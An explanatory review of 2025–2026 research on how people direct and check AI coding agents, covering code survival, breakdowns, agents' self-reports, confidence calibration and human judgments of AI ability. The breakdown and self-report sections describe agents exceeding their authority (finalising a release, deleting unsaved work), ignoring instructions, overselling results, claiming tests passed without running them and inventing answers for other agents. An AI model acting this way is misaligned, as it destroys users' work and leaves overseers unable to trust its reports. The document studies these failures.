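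Pushback also varies with the type of work. The rate was 74% for prompts about the visible parts of websites and apps, where users can see at once that something looks wrong and may care about details they never specified. Sessions with pushback can still turn out well. The model that rated sessions gave 87.5% of them a success score of at least 50 out of 100, and the typical user, the "expert nitpicker", corrects details without changing the goal. Much pushback is probably just people refining a first draft into what they wanted.

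### How much of the agent's code people keep

What people do with an agent's code is firmer evidence than what they type, because no model has to interpret it. Baumann and colleagues traced each line that an agent wrote through to the next commit and found that 59.4% of the agents' code survived. Of the code that didn't survive, people deleted most and agents rewrote some themselves. People kept 65.4% of the code that was still there when the agent finished.

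A developer might delete a line but move its idea somewhere else, so a deleted line isn't always wasted. The researchers checked 100 deletions by hand, and for 92 of them, nothing like the deleted code appeared in the commit.

The survival figure was only 44.3% in the April version, but the sample has also changed since then. The number of projects rose from 205 to 707, and Claude Code's share of the sessions fell from 85% to 69%, so the higher figure may not mean that agents improved.

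Baumann and colleagues sort sessions by who wrote the committed code, and call a session "vibe coding" when the agent wrote more than 99% of it. The share of such sessions rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months.

| | Agent wrote over 99% | Both wrote some | Person wrote all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sessions | 41.1% | 33.9% | 25.0% |
| Agent's code that survived | 65.0% | 55.9% | – |
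| Median cost per 100 committed lines | $2.71 | $0.92 | $1.33 |
| Median time per 100 committed lines | 10.7 minutes | 5.5 minutes | 7.6 minutes |
| New security flaws per 1,000 lines | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The higher survival rate for vibe coding could reflect better code or laxer scrutiny, and the other evidence doesn't show which. Users pushed back at about the same rate in every type of session, so the vibe coders were not simply accepting everything the agent produced. But their commits introduced security flaws at more than three times the rate of jointly written ones, as one would expect if fewer people were reading the code. An automatic scanner counted the flaws, and a third of its findings came from one rule about how projects refer to outside tools. The difference in flaws may therefore reflect the kind of file people leave to agents as much as how closely they check.

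The cost figures make shared work look cheaper than it is, because they divide the agent's costs by all the committed lines, including those the person wrote. A developer who writes half the code by hand will seem to get cheap results from the agent, because the figures leave out the hours spent typing outside the session.

### Who decides, and whose sessions succeed

For its expertise study, Anthropic had Claude list the meaningful decisions in each session and credit each one to the user or the agent. Planning decisions concern what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished. Execution decisions include which files to change and which commands to run. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

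That division, in which people choose the ends and agents choose the means, depends on being able to tell the two apart. Dropping 140 rows from a spreadsheet to get a script running would look like a choice of means, but it determined which supplier came out worst.

Each prompt led to about 10 actions on average. The average was about 8 when users made most of the execution decisions and about 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions.

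Claude also rated how expert each user seemed at the task, on a five-point scale. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they can state exactly which rules a script must enforce and notice when it mishandles an unusual case. Sessions with experts involved more than twice as many actions per prompt as sessions with novices (12 against 5) and about five times as much text. Most of that difference probably reflects what experts work on. After adjusting for the type and value of the work, the user's broad occupation and other factors, Anthropic found that each step up the scale was associated with only 9% more actions, which compounds to about 41% from the bottom of the scale to the top.

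Success followed a similar pattern. A session counts as a verified success if Claude judges that the user achieved their aim and the transcript contains at least one solid sign of it, such as passing tests, a matching commit or the user's explicit confirmation. Novices reached this standard in 15% of sessions, and users rated intermediate or higher in 28% to 33%. Novices were at least partly successful in far more sessions, 77%, compared with 91% to 92% for users rated intermediate or higher. On both measures, most of the gain came between novice and intermediate.

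Experts also recovered from trouble more often. In sessions with problems such as errors, failed tests or a frustrated user, novices reached verified success 4% of the time and experts 15%. Novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions without producing any code, while everyone else abandoned 5% to 7%. The comparison may understate the experts' advantage, because their troubled sessions tended to involve more valuable and probably harder work.

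All of these results share a weakness, because Claude judged both the user's expertise and the session's success from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was what the user asked Claude to verify, so a user who tells the agent to run the tests gets a higher expertise rating, and if the tests pass, they also provide the evidence for a verified success. Another sign was whether the user tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct the user, and users may look more competent when a session is going well. Anthropic compared sessions with similar work, value and subject matter, which addresses some alternative explanations but not the effect of judging expertise and success from the same transcript.

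Occupation is a partial check, because Claude inferred it from different clues, such as file names and the vocabulary of a trade. Occupation made little difference. Among sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. Managers did slightly better than software engineers. Anthropic notes that managers could be better at delegating, or could be more likely to say when they get what they asked for.

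The safest conclusion is that people who give precise instructions and ask for checks tend to have sessions that end with visible proof of success. It would take an experiment to find out whether teaching novices to do the same would improve the work itself.

### What goes wrong when users object

Tang and colleagues sorted their 16,118 breakdowns by form, and one breakdown could have more than one. These are the percentages for developers working inside a code editor and for those working from the command line, where they more often hand over a whole task:

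| Form of breakdown | All | Code editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.3 | 32.3 | 49.5 |
| Misread what the user wanted | 27.0 | 28.4 | 24.3 |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6 | 20.4 | 26.7 |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8 | 22.9 | 8.5 |
| Misdiagnosed the project or problem | 11.6 | 12.8 | 9.3 |
| Did more than the user asked | 10.2 | 11.5 | 7.8 |
| Botched a command or tool call | 2.9 | 2.1 | 4.3 |

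Faulty code was only the fourth most common problem. More often, the agent did competent work that the user had ruled out or never wanted. One agent was asked for a small database change to allow blanks in a single column and turned it into a full migration. Another responded to a request for pagination with infinite scrolling, when the developer wanted numbered pages. Some agents treated a question about the code as permission to change it.

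The study is less informative about causes. The most common label, at 36.5%, was failure to follow a clear instruction, which mostly restates the most common form of breakdown. The researchers' model could not determine a cause for another 26.9%. Two more informative labels were less common, with 15.4% of breakdowns attributed to an underspecified request and 11.1% to acting before looking closely enough at the project. Underspecified requests accounted for 44% of the cases in which the agent misread what the user wanted, which is the manager's situation. Even these labels are uncertain, since the two human experts agreed on only 65% of causes.

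Most breakdowns were easy to fix. In 90.5%, the only harm was extra effort for the user and some loss of trust. Another 8.4% damaged the code or the project in a way that was easy to reverse. Only 11 did damage that was hard to reverse, and most of those involved an agent exceeding its authority. One agent finalised a release without confirmation, and another rewrote a project's history and deleted unsaved work. Damage was more likely to affect external systems when the agent worked from the command line.

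Tang and colleagues counted a breakdown only if the developer corrected the agent or objected, so the study misses small bugs that developers fixed themselves without comment or never noticed. Faulty code is probably more common than the table suggests, since fixing it is often easier than arguing with the agent about it. Serious damage might also be more common, if some of it was discovered after the session ended.

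The same rule undermines one of the paper's main findings. Only 9.3% of breakdowns had a visible resolution, and in 91.5% of those the agent fixed the problem after the user pushed back. Tang and colleagues see this as evidence that safety depends on developers' oversight. But a mistake that the agent fixed before anyone objected would rarely have entered the sample, so the second figure was almost bound to be high and can't be used to judge how often agents correct themselves.

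Breakdowns per message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but cases where agents violated instructions or misreported their work made up a growing share of those that remained. This suggests that agents improved faster at coding than at following instructions or reporting accurately. These two problems may not have become more common, since the overall rate of breakdowns fell.

Breakdowns also tended to occur in consecutive sessions. After a session with a breakdown, the next session on the same project had a 52% chance of having one too, compared with 34% after a session without one. This may be because some projects are harder and some developers are quicker to complain. Still, a user who has just had a bad session has reason to watch the next one more closely.

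### Failures that nobody mentions

*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) examines how many failures a study of logs would miss if it relied on users' complaints. It uses 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024, which users had agreed to make public in return for free access. The conversations ranged from creative writing to translation, and the chatbot had none of the tools an agent has. Claude Opus 4.6 searched each conversation for signs of failure, whether or not the user had objected, and found at least one failure in 63% of them. In 79% of the failures, the user gave no sign that anything was wrong.

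Some of these users had been misled by a confident wrong answer. Others got a competent reply to a question they hadn't asked, or left. But 63% of the conversations consisted of a single message and a single reply, so there was no later message in which the user could have complained. Among longer conversations, which are a better comparison for agent sessions, 50% of the failures were invisible, so a count of complaints would still miss half of them.

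Because the models in those conversations are long out of date, Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of the single-message requests to four models available in early 2026. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. They also report that the great majority of the remaining failures were still invisible, but this means little because no user saw the new replies, so none could have objected.

Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can run the code and are often experts. This suggests that people catch mistakes less reliably in other fields than they do in the coding logs.

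Skilled users may also seem to have more failures because they object to more of them. For *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), Potts and Sudhof had Claude rate how skilfully people used ChatGPT in a sample that ran to July 2025. Failures occurred in 64% of the most skilled users' conversations and 24% of the least skilled users'. The skilled users took on harder tasks, and 22% of their failures were invisible, compared with 86% for the least skilled. The rating has the same weakness as Anthropic's measure of expertise. It counted passive acceptance against users, so people who objected to failures were more likely to be rated as skilled. Even so, a team that judged an agent by its complaint rate could easily conclude that it served beginners best.

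People may also question an AI less when it produces something that looks finished. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with its Claude chatbot from one week in January 2026, each with several exchanges. In about an eighth of them, Claude produced a document, an app, code or something similar. Users in those conversations were 14.7 percentage points more likely than other users to clarify their goal and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format. But they were 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning.

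A polished page may discourage questions, but Anthropic also suggests that factual precision may matter less in some of this work, such as designing a screen layout. Users may check results outside the session. If the manager had counted one supplier's orders again by hand, the log would have shown only a long pause before her next message.

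## Tests of what agents report about their own work

The catering manager's agent ended its turn by saying that it had analysed the orders and checked the figures. She could see the analysis, but she had only the agent's word that it had checked the figures. Researchers can test such statements against the log of tool calls, which the agent doesn't write. They can also ask an agent how likely its work is to be right, then find out whether it was. Nearly all of this research dates from 2026, and much of it concerns coding.

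### How much a summary leaves out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the plan, the log and the self-report in 5,851 sessions from an early release of SWE-chat. To do this, they sorted every planned step, tool call and claim into six types of action, such as reading a file, writing a file or running a command.

Suppose the manager asks her agent to correct the delivery dates in a spreadsheet, and the session leaves these records:

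- Plan: read the file, edit it, run a check.
- Log: read, read, read, edit, read, edit, read, edit.
- Report: "I edited the dates and ran a check."

Omission is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to:

omission = 1 − (actions that a claim refers to / all logged actions)

Each claim can match only one action. "I edited the dates" matches one of the three edits, and "ran a check" matches no action, so omission is 1 − 1/8 = 0.875.

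Recoverability is how much of the log a reader could reconstruct from the report alone. A language model played the reader and listed the types of action that the report implied. The researchers scored its list against the log:

recoverability = 2 × matches / (actions listed + actions logged)

Here the model would list one edit and one run. Only the edit is in the log, so the score is 2 × 1/(2 + 8) = 0.2, compared with 1 for a perfect reconstruction.

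In the real sessions, average omission was 0.906, which means that a report referred to about one action in eleven. Average recoverability was 0.20.

This much omission may not be a fault, since a summary is meant to be short. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made 4 claims. Each claim can match only one action, so a report with 4 claims could refer to at most 7% of 59 actions. The median report referred to about 5%, not far below that limit. An agent that wrote "I corrected the dates in all 39 files" would get credit for one edit and count as having omitted the other 38. The recoverability test is similarly strict. The researchers told the model not to add actions that a competent agent would probably have taken, but a developer knows without being told that agents read files before editing them.

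The omission rate was also only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. A more useful measure would weight each action by its consequences. A report can leave out five reads without harming the manager, but leaving out the 140 dropped orders would mislead her even if the report included everything else.

### Reports that resemble the plan

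Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked whether reports describe what the agent did or what it had said it would do. Their repair index is

(steps shared with the plan − steps shared with the log) / claims in the report

Shared steps must come in the same order in both records, though other steps may come between them. In the spreadsheet example, the plan contains an edit followed by a run, so it shares both steps with the report, while the log shares only the edit. The index is therefore (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. A positive value means the report is closer to the plan than to the work.

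Across the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median index was exactly zero, and the index was positive in 39% of sessions, so reports didn't favour the plan in general. But the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log (rank correlation 0.55). Adjusting for the lengths of the three records barely changed this relationship.

Some of this relationship follows from the definitions. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so no report can share more steps with the plan than with the log. The index can therefore be positive only when the agent skips or reorders planned steps, and its maximum rises with the number of steps skipped or reordered. Swapping reports between sessions at random and recalculating the index would help show how much of the drift is real.

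A model may use its plan as an outline for its summary, so the report may mislead users by including a check that the agent planned but never ran. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich don't claim that agents are hiding anything. Agents abandoned 28% of their planned steps on average, but how far they departed from the plan didn't predict whether the developer later changed the agent's code.

### Claims that the log doesn't support

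An attempt to count false claims in the same sessions failed. Simple matching rules settled nearly half of the claims, mostly by searching the log for a named file or command, and a language model judged most of the others. By this method, 35% of claims had no support. A human coder then checked 99 of the model's verdicts and agreed with only 55. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.185.

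The model was much too lenient, finding support for 66 of the 99 claims, while the human coder found support for 36. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that the true rate of unsupported claims is therefore above 35%, but they draw no conclusion from the 35% figure, which is too unreliable to support one. The human coder's verdicts can't be used to estimate the true rate either, because the 99 claims were a sample balanced across types of verdict.

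In two cases, an agent claimed an outcome without taking the action that would have produced it. One agent reported that all tests passed when it had only searched the text of the test files. Another said it had created a pull request (a proposal to merge code), but the log showed that it had only inspected an automated test run and read files. A user who doubts such a claim can ask the agent which command produced the result, then look for that command in the trace.

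For *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), the AI research lab Transluce had Claude Opus 5 read whole sessions and look for overselling. An agent oversells if its messages would give a reasonable user a better impression of the work than the agent's own evidence supports, and if it could easily have made an accurate statement, such as "I did not run the tests". Leaving out a harmless detail doesn't count.

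The judge found overselling in 34.7% of 4,788 sessions from SWE-chat and in 5.7% of 3,627 sessions from Transluce's own work. It rated 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of the Transluce sessions as severe, because the conduct was flagrant or the consequences were serious. In one severe case, a broken tool returned 16 blank answers to questions meant for the user. The agent made up all 16 answers and saved them as decisions for other agents to follow. In a mild case, an agent listed a menu link as "verified working" although it had never seen the page, which was behind a login.

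The 34.7% counts every session with at least one misleading claim, even if the claim concerns a side issue or the agent corrects it three turns later, so it isn't the share of final reports that are misleading. The severe figure is better supported than the total because a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argued against each severe verdict, and the researchers used the disagreements to refine their instructions. For the milder cases, Transluce doesn't report how often the judge agreed with human readers, which is the test that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's model failed.

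About 78% of the SWE-chat sessions used Claude Opus 4.6, so the result mostly describes one model that newer ones have replaced. Transluce doesn't explain why its own sessions had a rate six times lower. Its staff may give agents different work, use different models or ask more often for evidence. A user can't assume either rate applies to their own sessions.

### Confidence before, during and after a coding task

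An agent's report would be more useful if it included an accurate estimate of how likely the work was to be correct. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested such estimates on 100 programming tasks that typically required changes to several files. One agent attempted each task, and another agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. The estimating agent could read the code but not run it.

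These are the average estimates, in percent:

| | Actual success | Before the work | After the work | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35 | 70 | 73 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22 | 99 | 77 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 64 | 61 | 47 |

The agents greatly overestimated their chances of success. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were at least 70%, while only 11% of those for successful tasks were below 30%. Always predicting a model's average success rate would have given a better Brier score than any of the methods did. For Claude, that score would be about 0.20, compared with 0.26 for its best estimates.

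Seeing the finished code did not clearly help agents judge whether it worked. All three models separated successes from failures slightly better before the work began, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.64, than afterwards, with 0.51 to 0.58, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that plausible code reassures the reviewer. On one task, to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the estimated chance of success before the work was 45%, with a warning that the agent might not know the exact name of a setting. After seeing the code, the reviewer raised the estimate to 82%, but the code failed.

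Agents estimated their chance of success a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through a run, and these estimates tended to fall. Claude's went from 58% to 37% to 17%, ending below its true success rate. But Claude's confidence fell slightly more in runs that succeeded than in runs that failed, and the other two models showed no reliable difference. A user who interrupted an agent because its confidence was dropping would stop runs that were going to succeed about as often as runs that were going to fail.

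The right-hand column of the table shows results from a different prompt, which instructed the reviewer to look for bugs before giving an estimate. This lowered overconfidence in all three models. In one case, a one-line fix failed after the ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer found that another part of the program would still leave out the new field and gave the fix 25%. Looking for bugs first raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

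How useful the bug hunt was depended on the model. With GPT-5.2 Codex, confidence fell by about the same amount on successful and failed tasks (11 and 12 points), so the reviewer became less confident overall but no better at telling successes from failures. A simple statistical rescaling of the original estimates would have calibrated them better. With Claude, confidence fell by 16 points on failures and 8 on successes, and the AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64. This improvement is more valuable than a uniform drop in confidence, but with only 27 successes in the data, it could be luck.

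Agreement among several models wasn't a reliable sign that they were right either. In 87% of cases, all three agreed before the work began on whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When the models looked for bugs, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those. Newer models have replaced all three, and the reviewers in this study couldn't run tests, which a real reviewing agent usually can.

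### Why confidence means more at the end of a search

Agents that search the web seem to judge their work better when it is finished than when it is in progress. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open models answer hard research questions and state their confidence at every step. Halfway through, average confidence was 77%, compared with a success rate of 31%. By the end, confidence had fallen to 65%, which was still far too high.

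Discrimination changed much more, with the average AUROC rising from about 0.60 halfway through to 0.85 at the end. It was still below 0.70 when 90% of the steps were done. Li, Yu and colleagues attribute the late jump to changes of direction. On one set of questions, the agent dropped a line of search and tried another at least once in 87% of runs, and it did so an average of 8.5 times per run.

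One question asked for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. The agent searched first for headmasters who became ambassadors, then for headmasters with prize-winning pupils, and then for both clues together, while its confidence fell from 70% to 55%. The combined search led it to the right man, and its final confidence was 95%. Its confidence figures from before the combined search applied to approaches it later abandoned.

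Confidence reported at the end of a run is a much more useful warning than confidence reported halfway through. At the end, treating any confidence below 90% as a warning caught 76% of failures, and 88% of the flagged runs had failed. Halfway through, the same rule caught 96% of failures, but only because it flagged nearly every run. Of the flagged runs, 64% failed, compared with 62% of all runs. Restarting after a low final confidence, with a note that the previous answer was probably wrong, also gave more correct answers than pausing to reflect mid-run, and took about the same number of steps.

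The final AUROC of 0.85 is far above the 0.51 to 0.58 that Kaddour and colleagues found for finished code. The gap is probably not due to coding itself, because when Li, Yu and colleagues tried three of their models on command-line tasks, final confidence had an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.87. Those agents could run commands and see the results, and a research agent can check whether a name fits all the clues, while the reviewers who did badly could only read. Confidence may therefore be most informative when the agent has been able to test its answer, although the two studies also used different models and tasks.

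Halfway through the command-line tasks, the AUROC was 0.66 to 0.78, higher than for the research tasks. Agents changed direction less often in command-line tasks, perhaps because commands alter files, which makes earlier choices harder to undo. The manager's job had features of both kinds of task. Her agent could rerun its script, but nothing in the spreadsheet showed that a blank date meant a missing delivery.

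### Correcting overconfidence

Someone with records of an agent's past successes and failures can use them to correct its confidence. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, built a calibrator, a separate statistical model that estimates the chance of success from the whole run without using the agent's stated confidence. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) as it writes. The calibrator summarises these probabilities in 48 numbers, such as the uncertainty in the first and last steps and how much the uncertainty varied. It then uses logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, to turn the numbers into a probability of success.

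The table compares the agent's stated confidence with the better of two versions of the calibrator on three sets of questions:

| | ECE, stated | ECE, calibrator | AUROC, stated | AUROC, calibrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

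In the last row, calibration improved without much gain in discrimination. Agents expressed high confidence on these questions but nearly always failed them, so a calibrator could remove most of the calibration error just by learning to give low estimates. The calibrator was hardly better than the agents at identifying the few right answers.

A calibrator also has to suit the task. One trained on SimpleQA worked at least as well on another set of factual questions as a calibrator trained on that set. On GPQA, however, the SimpleQA calibrator had a calibration error of 0.304, three times that of a calibrator trained on GPQA. One trained on multiple-choice questions had an error of 0.504 on Humanity's Last Exam, little better than the agent's own claims. Zhang and colleagues also trained a general calibrator on seven sets of questions and tested it on GAIA, a test of planning and tool use that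 was not among the seven. Its calibration error was 0.118, slightly better than the 0.142 of a calibrator trained on GAIA itself, but its AUROC was worse (0.647 against 0.686). The method needs the token probabilities, which many commercial products don't show, so it is mostly a tool for developers.

The other approach is to train the agent to state better numbers. In Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, the agent states its confidence c at each step and receives a reward when the run ends:

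reward = 1 − (c − outcome)²

The score is one minus the Brier score, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. An agent gets the highest average score by stating its true chance of success. If that chance is 20%, an agent that states 20% scores 0.84 on average, and one that states 90% scores 0.35.

Hathidara used four variants of this reward to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on household tasks in a text-based game. The calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the agent still solved about a fifth of the tasks. Hathidara points out that much of the fall came from the model learning the base rate. Only 6% of all steps belonged to successful runs, because failed runs lasted longer, and the model's average confidence dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%.

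Discrimination improved less. Over the first three steps, the AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of early steps where the agent was most confident, the share from successful runs rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

Hathidara then separated two skills that an ordinary AUROC mixes together. An agent's confidence might help identify which tasks are too hard for it, or which of several attempts at the same task is going well. Training mainly improved the first. On the household tasks, the agent got no better at distinguishing good attempts from bad ones, though it did improve early in the run in a second text-based game. Such an agent could help the manager decide which jobs to hand over, but if she ran the supplier analysis twice and got different answers, its confidence might not help her choose between them. Nobody has shown that the method works on models of the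 size people use for office work.

### How people read a model's confidence

Even a well-calibrated agent helps only if the user correctly understands how confident it is. Steyvers and colleagues use the term "calibration gap" for the difference between a model's internal confidence and people's confidence in its answer. In their example, a model assigns its multiple-choice answer a 46% chance of being right, while a person who reads its explanation puts the chance at 95%.

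Some of the 301 people in the experiments read the explanations that the models wrote by default, and they generally overestimated how often the answers were right. They had little else to judge by, since people without specialist knowledge had scored close to chance on the multiple-choice questions in earlier research. The manager had more to judge by because she remembered that supplier B had let her down.

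The choice of questions may have widened the gap. The researchers picked questions to spread the models' internal confidence evenly from low to high, so the models answered only 50% to 63% correctly. People used to more accurate chatbots would tend to overestimate these models. This affects the size of the overestimate more than the finding that people were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

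Other participants read explanations rewritten in nine versions per answer, combining three levels of expressed certainty with three lengths. People were more confident in an answer when its wording expressed more certainty, so a model can convey its doubts through wording. But longer explanations also raised their confidence, so a detailed closing message from an agent may seem more reliable than it is. The experiments used only single answers to quiz and exam questions.

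Matching a model's wording to its internal confidence helped people, but that confidence came from token probabilities, which were fairly informative. Matching an agent's wording to its stated confidence could make things worse. If an agent states 77% confidence but succeeds only 22% of the time, its report would sound too confident, and people would probably believe it.

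## How well people judge what an AI can do

Before the catering manager could steer her agent or check its page, she had to decide whether to give it the supplier analysis. She could not have settled this by asking the agent, because models tend to overestimate their chances of success. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found this even on single-step coding tasks. The decision therefore depends largely on the user's own judgment of what the agent can do, which people tend to form much as they would about a colleague.

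### Inferring one ability from another

An error on an easy problem is a good reason to doubt a person's answers to harder ones, but a weaker reason to doubt a language model's. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) compared people with ChatGPT 3.5 on 414 problems from an international school maths test. ChatGPT solved 82% of them and the average person 67%, but the problems that people found hard were no harder for ChatGPT. The 911 participants who predicted ChatGPT's results still expected it to do worse on those problems, though human difficulty affected their predictions about half as strongly as it affected predictions about another person. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one.

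Experience did not fully correct this. In a second experiment, 117 people repeatedly chose whether a human or the AI should attempt a problem, and learned each time whether their pick had succeeded. The AI solved 66% of both the easy and the hard problems, while humans solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard set. After 60 choices, 34% of participants gave the AI both sets when it had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, compared with 15% when it appeared as a plain "black box". *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) likewise found that people expected an AI's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

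The same habit can make people reject a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents some useless answers from a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Some were mistakes a person might make, such as explaining where to install a car seat when the question was which one to buy. Others were equally useless but stranger. Parents who saw the stranger mistakes were less likely to ask for a link to the chatbot (39% compared with 49%), although most of its answers were very useful.

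Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, use the term "human generalization function" for how people predict a model's other answers from the ones they have seen. They argue that a model's value depends partly on this function, because people choose which questions to give the model. They give an example in which a more capable model can do worse as a result. Suppose a user has 100 questions each on arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus. Model A can do only arithmetic. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first.

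The user sees that A is limited, gives it only the arithmetic, and gets 100 right answers. B succeeds with the harder calculus, so the user gives it everything and gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. Although B can answer every question that A can, the user is worse off with B if the 100 wrong answers do more harm than the 100 extra right answers do good.

To see how people generalise, Vafa and his colleagues collected 18,972 judgements. Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then revised the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. A statistical model fitted to the judgements predicted that people would revise their estimate 46% of the time after seeing a wrong answer and 32% of the time after seeing a right one.

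The researchers then used this statistical model to compare people's expectations with the actual answers of eight language models. If b is the expected chance of a right answer, each question scores

b if the answer is right, and α(1 − b) if it is wrong

where α is the weight on wrong answers. The total is divided by the highest possible total, so a perfect match scores 1. A user with a given α should rely on the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99. With the 50% threshold, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight, at 0.569, and the small model Alpaca had the worst, at 0.466. With the 99% threshold the order reversed, and GPT-4 came last with 0.379 while Alpaca came first with 0.392.

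That reversal is small, and it doesn't mean that users would have been safer with Alpaca. When α is 99, the score is close to people's average doubt about the questions a model gets wrong. People gave both models a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly, with GPT-4 only a point or two higher. The score is also divided by the highest possible total, so GPT-4 gets almost no credit for making fewer mistakes. The better-supported finding is that people could not tell where the more capable model would fail. But they had seen only one answer before judging, and all eight models are long out of date.

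### The uneven boundary

The best-known evidence on people misjudging an AI at work comes from a 2023 experiment on GPT-4 use, which Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues ran with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Their paper, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, first appeared as a working paper that September. It uses "jagged frontier" to describe the uneven boundary of AI ability, where two tasks that look equally hard to a professional can fall on opposite sides.

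About half the consultants worked through 18 small tasks on launching a new shoe, from listing ideas to drafting a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 did such work well. The other consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most growth potential, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. The spreadsheet seemed complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer, and GPT-4 got it wrong when given the instructions and files. Within each group, the researchers randomly assigned consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in prompting it.

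| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: quality (1 to 10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brand case: right recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand case: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Brand case: coherence (1 to 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

On the shoe tasks, consultants with GPT-4 also worked about 25% faster. On the brand case, they were 19 percentage points less likely to be right, averaged over the two AI groups. Training seems to have made the loss worse, though the difference between the trained and untrained groups narrowly missed statistical significance. Graders who didn't know the right answer found the AI-assisted recommendations more coherent, even when they were wrong, so a manager who judged the reports by how well they argued would have preferred the group that was wrong most often.

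In both the brand case and the catering manager's problem, the data looked complete but the missing fact was somewhere else. The brand case result shows that AI can lead skilled people to make an error that most of them would have avoided alone. It doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary consulting, because the researchers adjusted the case until GPT-4 failed it and the experiment included no other task of its kind. Professional knowledge didn't protect these consultants from the error, although users who seem expert have more successful sessions in Anthropic's logs.

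AI can do much more than it could at the time of GPT-4. In September 2025, graders in an OpenAI test rated Claude Opus 4.1's output at least as good as an expert's on 47.6% of 220 office tasks, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). Longer jobs were still difficult for agents a few months later. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 480 tasks, written by investment bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers, that required work across several files and applications. In January 2026, the best agent completed 24.0% of them on the first attempt.

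By September 2026 the best agent, built on Claude Opus 5.5, was completing 80.0% of the consulting tasks, according to *Best AI models for management consulting agents* by Mercor, the company that made the benchmark. The January figure of 24% isn't directly comparable, because it also covers banking and law. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) adds that the public leaderboard uses maximum reasoning effort and the latest set of tools, so its scores are hard to compare with results from other setups. But on Mercor's page, Gemini 3.5 Flash completed 19.7% of the consulting tasks and the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 77.5%, so much of the improvement must come from the models.

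The boundary between what AI can and can't do is still uneven. Mercor reports that agents have most trouble with exact calculations under rounding and formatting rules. In one sample task, an agent fails if it gives a difference as 4.8 when told to round down to 4. Few people would expect an agent that can analyse a market to make that mistake. Mercor sells evaluations by human consultants, so it has a commercial interest in saying that experts must still review the work. However, a failure rate of one in five supports its advice.

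### Predicted, perceived and measured speed

People can also misjudge whether an AI saves them time. In a trial in early 2025, the evaluation group METR had 16 experienced open-source developers do 246 tasks on their own projects, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

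That slowdown is from early 2025 and shouldn't be used to estimate the effect of today's tools. In February, METR (2026) published results from a second trial, which began in August 2025 and covered over 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial.

| | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
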